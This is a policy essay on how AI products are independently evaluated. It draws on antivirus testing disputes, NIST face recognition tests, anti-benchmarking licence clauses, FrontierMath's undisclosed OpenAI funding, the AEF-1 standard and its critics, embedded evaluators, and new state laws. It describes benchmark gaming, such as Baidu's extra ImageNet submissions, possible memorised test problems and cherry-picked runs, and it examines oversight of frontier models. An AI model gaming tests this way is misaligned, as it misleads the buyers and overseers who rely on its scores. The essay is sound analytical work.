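Antivirus software resembles AI products more closely than bonds or drugs do. Vendors update it daily, and the threats it faces change just as fast. Labs such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives therefore test it every month or two with recent malware, so a vendor can't do well just by memorizing an old test set. AI evaluators could do the same with tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as new court decisions or recent software bugs. The cost depends on the grading. An antivirus lab knows which files are malicious, but somebody has to pay lawyers to decide what a good answer about a new court decision would say.

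Vendors have long complained, sometimes with good reason, that labs tested their products badly. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued a testing company, NSS Labs, to stop it from publishing a poor result for CrowdStrike's product. The court refused to block publication, and buyers could read the result for two years before the companies settled in 2019. When they settled, NSS retracted the result and said that its test had been incomplete and that the product had not been properly configured.

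The antivirus industry responded to bad tests by founding the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008. Both vendors and testing labs belong to it, but vendors far outnumber labs. In 2018 it adopted a standard under which a lab publishes its test plan, notifies the vendors whose products it will test, and gives them a chance to comment on the plan and dispute the results.

NSS objected, and in September 2018 it sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that the vendors had broken antitrust law by agreeing not to deal with labs that didn't follow the standard. AMTSO denied the accusations. NSS dropped the case in 2019, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS went out of business in October 2020, citing the pandemic.

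CrowdStrike's dispute shows why a vendor should be able to check how a lab configures its product before the results are published, but NSS's shows the danger of letting vendors write that right into a standard they control, because they can then use it to exclude labs they don't like. No solid evidence shows that the AMTSO standard made test results more flattering, and some labs have followed it willingly. Still, a group made up mostly of vendors is unlikely to adopt a rule that most vendors would find painful, such as testing without notice.

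Advance notice of a test would matter at least as much in AI. A vendor that knew a test of contract review was coming could improve its prompts for that task within days, but that would not help a buyer with a different task. A better rule would let vendors check the settings and correct factual errors. It would not let them learn the tasks or the exact date beforehand, or vote on whether the lab can publish.

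Industry rule-writing has worked better in MLPerf, a set of tests that measures how fast computers run AI models. Academics and large companies set it up in 2018. In its stricter division, according to Stenstrom and colleagues, every entrant must run the same model to the same quality standard and disclose its hardware and software. The results then mostly measure speed, which is much less open to argument than the quality of a legal memo. MLPerf is therefore weak evidence that AI companies could write fair rules for testing reliability.

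### Face recognition tests at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested face recognition systems since 1994. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen, then publishes the results with each developer's name. NIST has no product to sell and doesn't need the developers' fees. Keeping the photographs private makes it harder to tune a system to the test.

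In 2018 NIST reported that the best software it tested failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. Most of the improvement came from better neural networks, which would have arrived without NIST. The tests let buyers see which companies had really improved.

NIST has also published results that vendors had little reason to look for. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms did far better than others, which a buyer could not have learned from an average score.

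Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the study of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, told Lerner, a Law360 columnist, that NIST's tests had kept face recognition vendors more honest. He added that a version for legal products would need a lot of resources. Ho also co-wrote the paper by Guha and colleagues that recommends NIST's model for well-funded legal benchmarks, so his comment isn't a separate endorsement. Neither source includes measurements of vendors' honesty before and after the tests began.

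The arrangement suits face recognition for reasons that often don't apply to other kinds of AI. NIST could get millions of photographs from government records, and it usually knows whether two of them show the same person. Once it has the photographs, grading another system costs very little. In law, an expert has to grade every new answer. Suppose an agency tested ten legal products on 500 questions, with two lawyers each spending 15 minutes grading every answer. That would take 2,500 hours, or $375,000 at $150 an hour. Repeating the test four times a year to keep up with new versions would cost $1.5 million. A government could easily afford this for one market, but the same agency would also be asked to test products in medicine, coding and many other fields.

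NIST can also run the developers' software on its own computers, so the photographs never leave the building. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's servers or those of a cloud company, so an evaluator has to send its questions there. Amazon's face recognition service was missing from the 2019 report for a similar reason. The company said the service ran in the cloud and couldn't be submitted in the form the test required.

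Evaluators can reduce this risk with contracts. Stenstrom and colleagues, for example, used only hosts eligible for an arrangement not to keep the data. But the evaluator has to trust the host to comply. Replacing the questions after each round is safer but more expensive.

Developers can learn about a hidden test from their scores, even if they never see the answers. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu admitted to breaking the rules of ImageNet, an image recognition contest that allowed two submissions a week. Its team had used several accounts to submit far more often, and could use the scores to learn which changes helped on the hidden test. NIST limits how often a developer can submit software. An AI evaluator would need a similar limit, but for products that change every few weeks, this would leave some versions on sale without a score.

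A developer can also send NIST a version of its product that is too slow or expensive to sell. Testers could avoid this by buying the product through an ordinary customer account, which would also work for cloud services.

Guha and colleagues write that NIST would have been a candidate to run legal benchmarks before recent government cuts, and could become one again with enough resources. A government-run test takes no money from vendors but depends on politicians to keep funding it.

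### Contracts that forbid benchmarking

Even when an evaluator buys a product anonymously, the license may forbid publishing the results. Software companies have used such terms since the 1980s, when David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a test in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then changed its license to ban customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Other companies copied the ban, and such terms are still called DeWitt clauses.

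Some AI companies also use such bans. Stenstrom and colleagues reviewed the public terms of the companies whose models and servers they used in August and September 2026. They found one explicit ban that applied to their study, at the hosting company whose name they withheld. That company's copy of the model outscored the copies at the two hosts they could name, so the ban hid what may have been a good result. Public terms are also an incomplete record, since a private contract with a large customer can override them.

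License clauses that restrict testing or publishing results aren't always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made the McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. But the ruling depended on wording that the court found deceptive, so it didn't make all such bans illegal. A university or a small testing company may not want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a particular clause is enforceable. CrowdStrike's lawsuit against NSS relied partly on license terms that restricted testing.

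Vendors have a legitimate worry about careless tests, and a narrower clause can address it. Amazon's cloud business lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let Amazon test their own products in return. Similar terms would let an AI vendor show where a bad test went wrong without letting it block the publication of sound ones.

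## Independence rules for AI evaluators

A contract can also stop an evaluator from revealing who funds it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished math problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

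OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from having the problems without training on them, by trying several versions of a model, or several settings, and announcing the best result.

In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged its mistake and promised to be clearer with future contributors about funding and data access from the outset. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that does much worse on those problems than on the rest may have memorized solutions. But 50 problems are too few to detect a small difference. A model that scored 25% on 250 problems would have to score about 13 points lower on the 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The check could therefore detect memorization that accounted for more than half of the model's score,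 but not memorization that accounted for a fifth of it.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI's figure of 25% was false, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Still, anyone who bought access to o3 because of OpenAI's figure got a model that scored much lower in Epoch's test.

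### A standard written by evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Transluce's *Governance* page says that the nonprofit evaluator founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own independence. Critics feared that antivirus vendors would write rules to suit themselves, and evaluators might similarly be strict about AI companies' conduct but lenient about their own ties.

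In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about embedded evaluators, who get employee-like access inside an AI company. The table combines the main conditions in the letter with those in AEF-1. The entries on access and methods follow the summary by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

| Subject | Condition | Document |
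|---|---|---|
| Control | The company under test does not control the evaluator organizationally or financially | AEF-1 |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses potential conflicts, including a competitor's shares in it and staff who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor | AEF-1 |
| Access | At least open-ended questioning of the model, ideally access to its internal workings, with enough time and computing power | AEF-1 |
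| Methods | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | AEF-1 |
| Other business | AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it | 2026 letter |
| Payment | No payment or reward depends on the findings | 2026 letter |
| Publication | The company may remove information only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and intellectual property | 2026 letter |
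| Retaliation | The evaluator has protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | 2026 letter |

Epoch's FrontierMath contract with OpenAI would have broken the disclosure condition, because Epoch couldn't name its funder. But it would have met the payment condition, since OpenAI paid for the problems regardless of how its models scored.

A ban on contingent payment also does not remove the most common incentive, repeat business. Suppose an evaluator earns a flat $1 million per assessment, and a favorable report raises its chance of being hired again from 50% to 90%. The favorable report is then worth an extra $400,000 in expected revenue, even though no payment formally depends on the findings. The letter therefore also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

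### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. Bak-Coleman argues that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that Bak-Coleman links to the effective altruism movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell had similar ties to the organizations that inspect them.

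The ties are real, but it is less clear which way they would bias evaluations. A donor with shares in an AI company gains from reassuring reports. But many of these donors give money because they believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they may prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman calls such beliefs "crank claims", which suggests he should worry about reports that exaggerate danger at least as much as about reports that are too lenient. He says he made his diagram of the ties with extensive help from AI, and he asks readers to report errors.

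People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, but he was not persuaded. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists what he considers loopholes in the standard and illustrates them with a story about a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. He then assesses the company while his sister offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

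The checklist's question about employment is too narrow. It covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone who has just finished consulting there or is waiting for a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

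However, AEF-1 also has a general condition that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Most people would count a pending job offer as a conflict, so the standard arguably requires evaluators to disclose one even though the checklist doesn't cover it. This condition is weak because evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant. Adding a look-back period to the checklist question would take almost no effort. Readers would then know which evaluators are former employees, and those evaluators, who often have the most relevant expertise, could still take part.

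The text of AEF-1 also supports Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors. AEF-1 forbids the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but this condition does not apply to the company's rivals. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that tests Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

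Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. Anthropic's stake would also give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI rather than lenient, though that can mislead readers too. OpenAI might reasonably worry about what an evaluator partly owned by a rival could learn. Bak-Coleman cites a sensible compromise used by the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose guideline panels let members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

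Bak-Coleman's case is more mixed on family and donors. A sister's shares can influence an evaluator, but a rule covering every relative and friend would require evaluators to know other people's investments. A practical rule would cover only the interests evaluators know about. Donors are easier to deal with because an evaluator usually has only a few large ones and can ask about their investments. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 allows a donor to hold an undisclosed stake in an AI company. If so, an evaluator can say that it takes no money from the industry while depending on a donor whose wealth is tied to it.

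His remaining objection, that evaluators may hold back to keep their access, is harder to fix. Disclosure hardly helps, because every embedded evaluator has the same conflict. In its letter, the Forum calls for protection against retaliation, but a company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can always give another reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the company can't restrict them when it dislikes where the review is heading. This protects access for the current review but not for the next one. A contract for several years of access would help more, as would a law requiring companies to admit evaluators.

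Adan and colleagues raise a similar problem with computing power. They classified twelve African AI evaluation projects by who designed each test and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed. Projects that controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. This result is partly built into the method, since one of their criteria for independence is that evaluators can test a system critically without putting their resources at risk. The classification is still useful for thinking about free computing credits from AI companies, which they count as giving an evaluator only partial control.

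### Paying Accenture

In September 2026, after public pressure over AI risks, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators. That month Anthropic named Faculty, a British AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and, according to The Next Web, said in its announcement that such evaluation shouldn't work this way.

Accenture is also one of Anthropic's business partners. In December 2025 the two announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. If an evaluation damaged Claude's reputation, Accenture could lose some of those sales.

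In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial part of this test, since it has annual revenue of around $70 billion and can survive without Anthropic. But it seems to fail the condition in the Forum's letter, which rules out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with AI companies.

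Both definitions have flaws. Anthropic's allows a huge company to evaluate a partner whose products it sells. The Forum's would exclude most large consultancies and leave the work to small nonprofits, which may depend much more heavily on a few donors and on continued access. Accenture's size gives it some protection against pressure, but the employees who run the evaluation may care more about their own unit's contracts than about the whole company's revenue. However, Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that focuses on biological risks.

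### Who decides what to publish

An independent evaluator is of little use to the public if the company it evaluates can edit its report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that evaluators' main findings should reach the public unedited by the company, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. But on October 13 Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication until at least October 5. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Reuters report.

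Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had removed a lot. One of the sources told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

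Anthropic's exception for new firms is a problem because these firms have the least power to resist. An inexperienced evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct factual errors or publish a reply. A right of approval also lets it block a correct report.

The companies' worry about trade secrets is legitimate, because an embedded evaluator could learn how a company trains its models and then work for a rival. According to Stan, the companies and evaluators discussed having staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two AI companies at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to compare companies.

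METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove without changing the conclusions. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

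In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could help other AI developers. METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

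METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic publicly, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had little reason to do. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

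These terms are much better than a right of approval. But readers can't check evidence they can't see, so they have to rely more on METR's judgment. Conflicts of interest therefore matter more than they would in a fully public test.

Bak-Coleman points out that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during this assessment. METR disclosed the talks but correctly answered "No" on the AEF-1 checklist, because the evaluator didn't work for Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman notes that the assessment came before Anthropic's stock market listing, when a job with shares could be especially valuable. The team was also so small that one person could have done much of the work.

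METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a better test than the checklist. METR asks staff to write down any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed, and then to consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders would probably trust the assessment less if the person had helped write the conclusions, but not if they had only prepared data for colleagues to check. The job talks don't show that METR softened anything, and its disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it didn't.

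### What the new laws require

Several American states have passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. The table is based on the description of these laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

| Law | Who it covers | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
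| California SB 813 | organizations that want to be IVOs | requires them to get a designation from the state by showing expertise, independence and documented methods | by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | requires them to register with the state | by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | large developers of frontier AI models | requires a yearly independent audit concerning catastrophic risks | from 2028 |
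| Connecticut HB 5222 | up to five IVOs that the state selects | sets up a pilot program to assess AI systems against state risk standards | passed in May 2026 |

Of the four, only the Illinois law clearly requires AI developers to undergo an evaluation. California will decide who can call itself an IVO, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire one, so a vendor that expects a bad result can choose not to be tested. The designation could still be useful if hospitals or law firms began to reject products without a report from a designated evaluator.

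The California rules also mainly address whether an evaluator is qualified and independent in general, which may not be enough. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, the same audit firms reported honestly under one payment system and falsely under another. A firm can have every qualification the state requires and still want to please the client that chose it. Connecticut's pilot may come closer to solving this problem because the state selects the organizations.

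Congress is considering stronger rules. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft from June would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation do most of the licensing. Both proposals concern catastrophic risks. Ohio has proposed a voluntary license, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

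Supporters of these laws often cite polls in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% called them an important first step. Those figures come from Fathom, an organization that campaigns for IVOs. Most people had probably never heard of an IVO before the survey described one, so the wording may have strongly affected their answers.

### Pooling the money

The laws mostly don't specify who should pay for evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they selected. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because charitable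 funding has been too small and unpredictable.

A common fund would weaken each company's influence over evaluators. A company that pays for an entire evaluation program can end it by leaving, but if five companies pay equal shares, one that leaves takes only a fifth of the money. The companies would still share some interests. None of them would welcome a finding that AI agents in general are too unreliable for some profitable kind of work, and all five could cut a voluntary fund's budget together. A compulsory fee set by law would prevent this.

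The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the forum, so the tested companies would be in charge at first, when the fund would presumably decide who qualifies as an evaluator and what evaluators may publish. People outside those companies would need to take over those decisions early. Replacing charitable donations with company money would also do little to satisfy Bak-Coleman, who objects to the donors because of their ties to the same companies.

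Pooling the money that pays evaluators does not stop companies from shopping for favorable results if they can still choose the evaluator. Suppose five honest evaluators use slightly different methods, and each independently has a 30% chance of reaching a favorable conclusion about a borderline product. A company that can get provisional opinions from all five and publish the best one has an 83% chance of getting at least one favorable opinion (1 − 0.7^5). If a central body instead assigns one evaluator at random and always publishes the result, the chance is 30%.

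Random assignment needs several qualified evaluators without serious conflicts of interest. These may be hard to find in frontier AI safety, where few organizations have the expertise and many of their staff have worked for AI companies. If only three organizations can assess a certain risk and two have ties to the developer, only one is left to choose from. The central body could then accept an evaluator with a conflict, disclose the conflict, and pay another organization to recheck part of the work.

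The markets for legal and coding products should have fewer of these problems. Many lawyers can grade a legal answer, and many programmers can judge whether a review comment is right. Grading quarterly tests of ten legal products would cost an estimated $1.5 million a year, which would require an average fee of $150,000 per vendor. Thomson Reuters could easily afford this, but a start-up might not. A fee based on revenue would keep small vendors from leaving the market or staying out of the test because of the cost.

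### Legal, medical and coding products

Few of these rules apply to the products that lawyers, doctors and programmers buy. The Illinois law covers large developers of frontier models and concerns catastrophic risks. A report under that law could cover in detail whether a model might help someone make a weapon without addressing whether a legal research tool built on the same model cites overruled cases. Many of the errors in such tools also come from parts that the vendor adds, such as the search system and the instructions to the model.

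In *Key Institutional Considerations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury, Schwartz and Waters criticize this focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. They argue that an evaluator should assess a particular AI service in the setting where people use it. For example, the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the first use needs an independent evaluation. They also argue that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to other customers or workflows. Epic's sepsis model had varying results at different hospitals, which supports this point.

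The authors have an interest in a wider duty to evaluate AI, because it would probably mean more work for the evaluation organizations that employ them, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence. But they don't recommend an independent evaluation in every case, and they accept that a company's internal tests are sometimes enough. They would base the decision on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does without human oversight, and whether existing regulators can assess it.

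By those criteria, the case for independent evaluation is strong for a sepsis model, since a missed case can be fatal. It is weaker for a tool that reviews code for ordinary business software, because programmers can check its comments and usually undo mistakes. Legal research tools fall in between. A lawyer can check a citation, but a client who loses in court because the lawyer didn't check may have no remedy.

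The AEF-1 conditions on control, disclosure and methods would work for any of these products. The rules on embedding are less relevant. An evaluator needs deep access to study how a company trains a frontier model, but can measure a legal research tool's error rate using an ordinary account, a list of questions and lawyers to grade the answers. The answers also reveal few trade secrets, so a vendor has much less reason to demand control over publication than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

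Some people who evaluate such products have endorsed stricter rules for frontier AI. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI and Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity. The letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier companies and should keep full editorial control. Vals' legal reports covered products from at least one of its customers, and vendors could withdraw their results. This doesn't break the letter's conditions, which apply only to embedded evaluators, but the reasons for those conditions also apply to comparisons of legal products.

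UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* page describes how the school assesses AI products for medical education. The fee doesn't depend on a favorable result, and the applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. The assessors fix the clinical cases, guides to expected answers and scoring criteria before they see any of the product's output, so they can't choose how to score refusals after learning which method would help the applicant. But assessment is voluntary, so it provides no evidence about products whose makers never apply.
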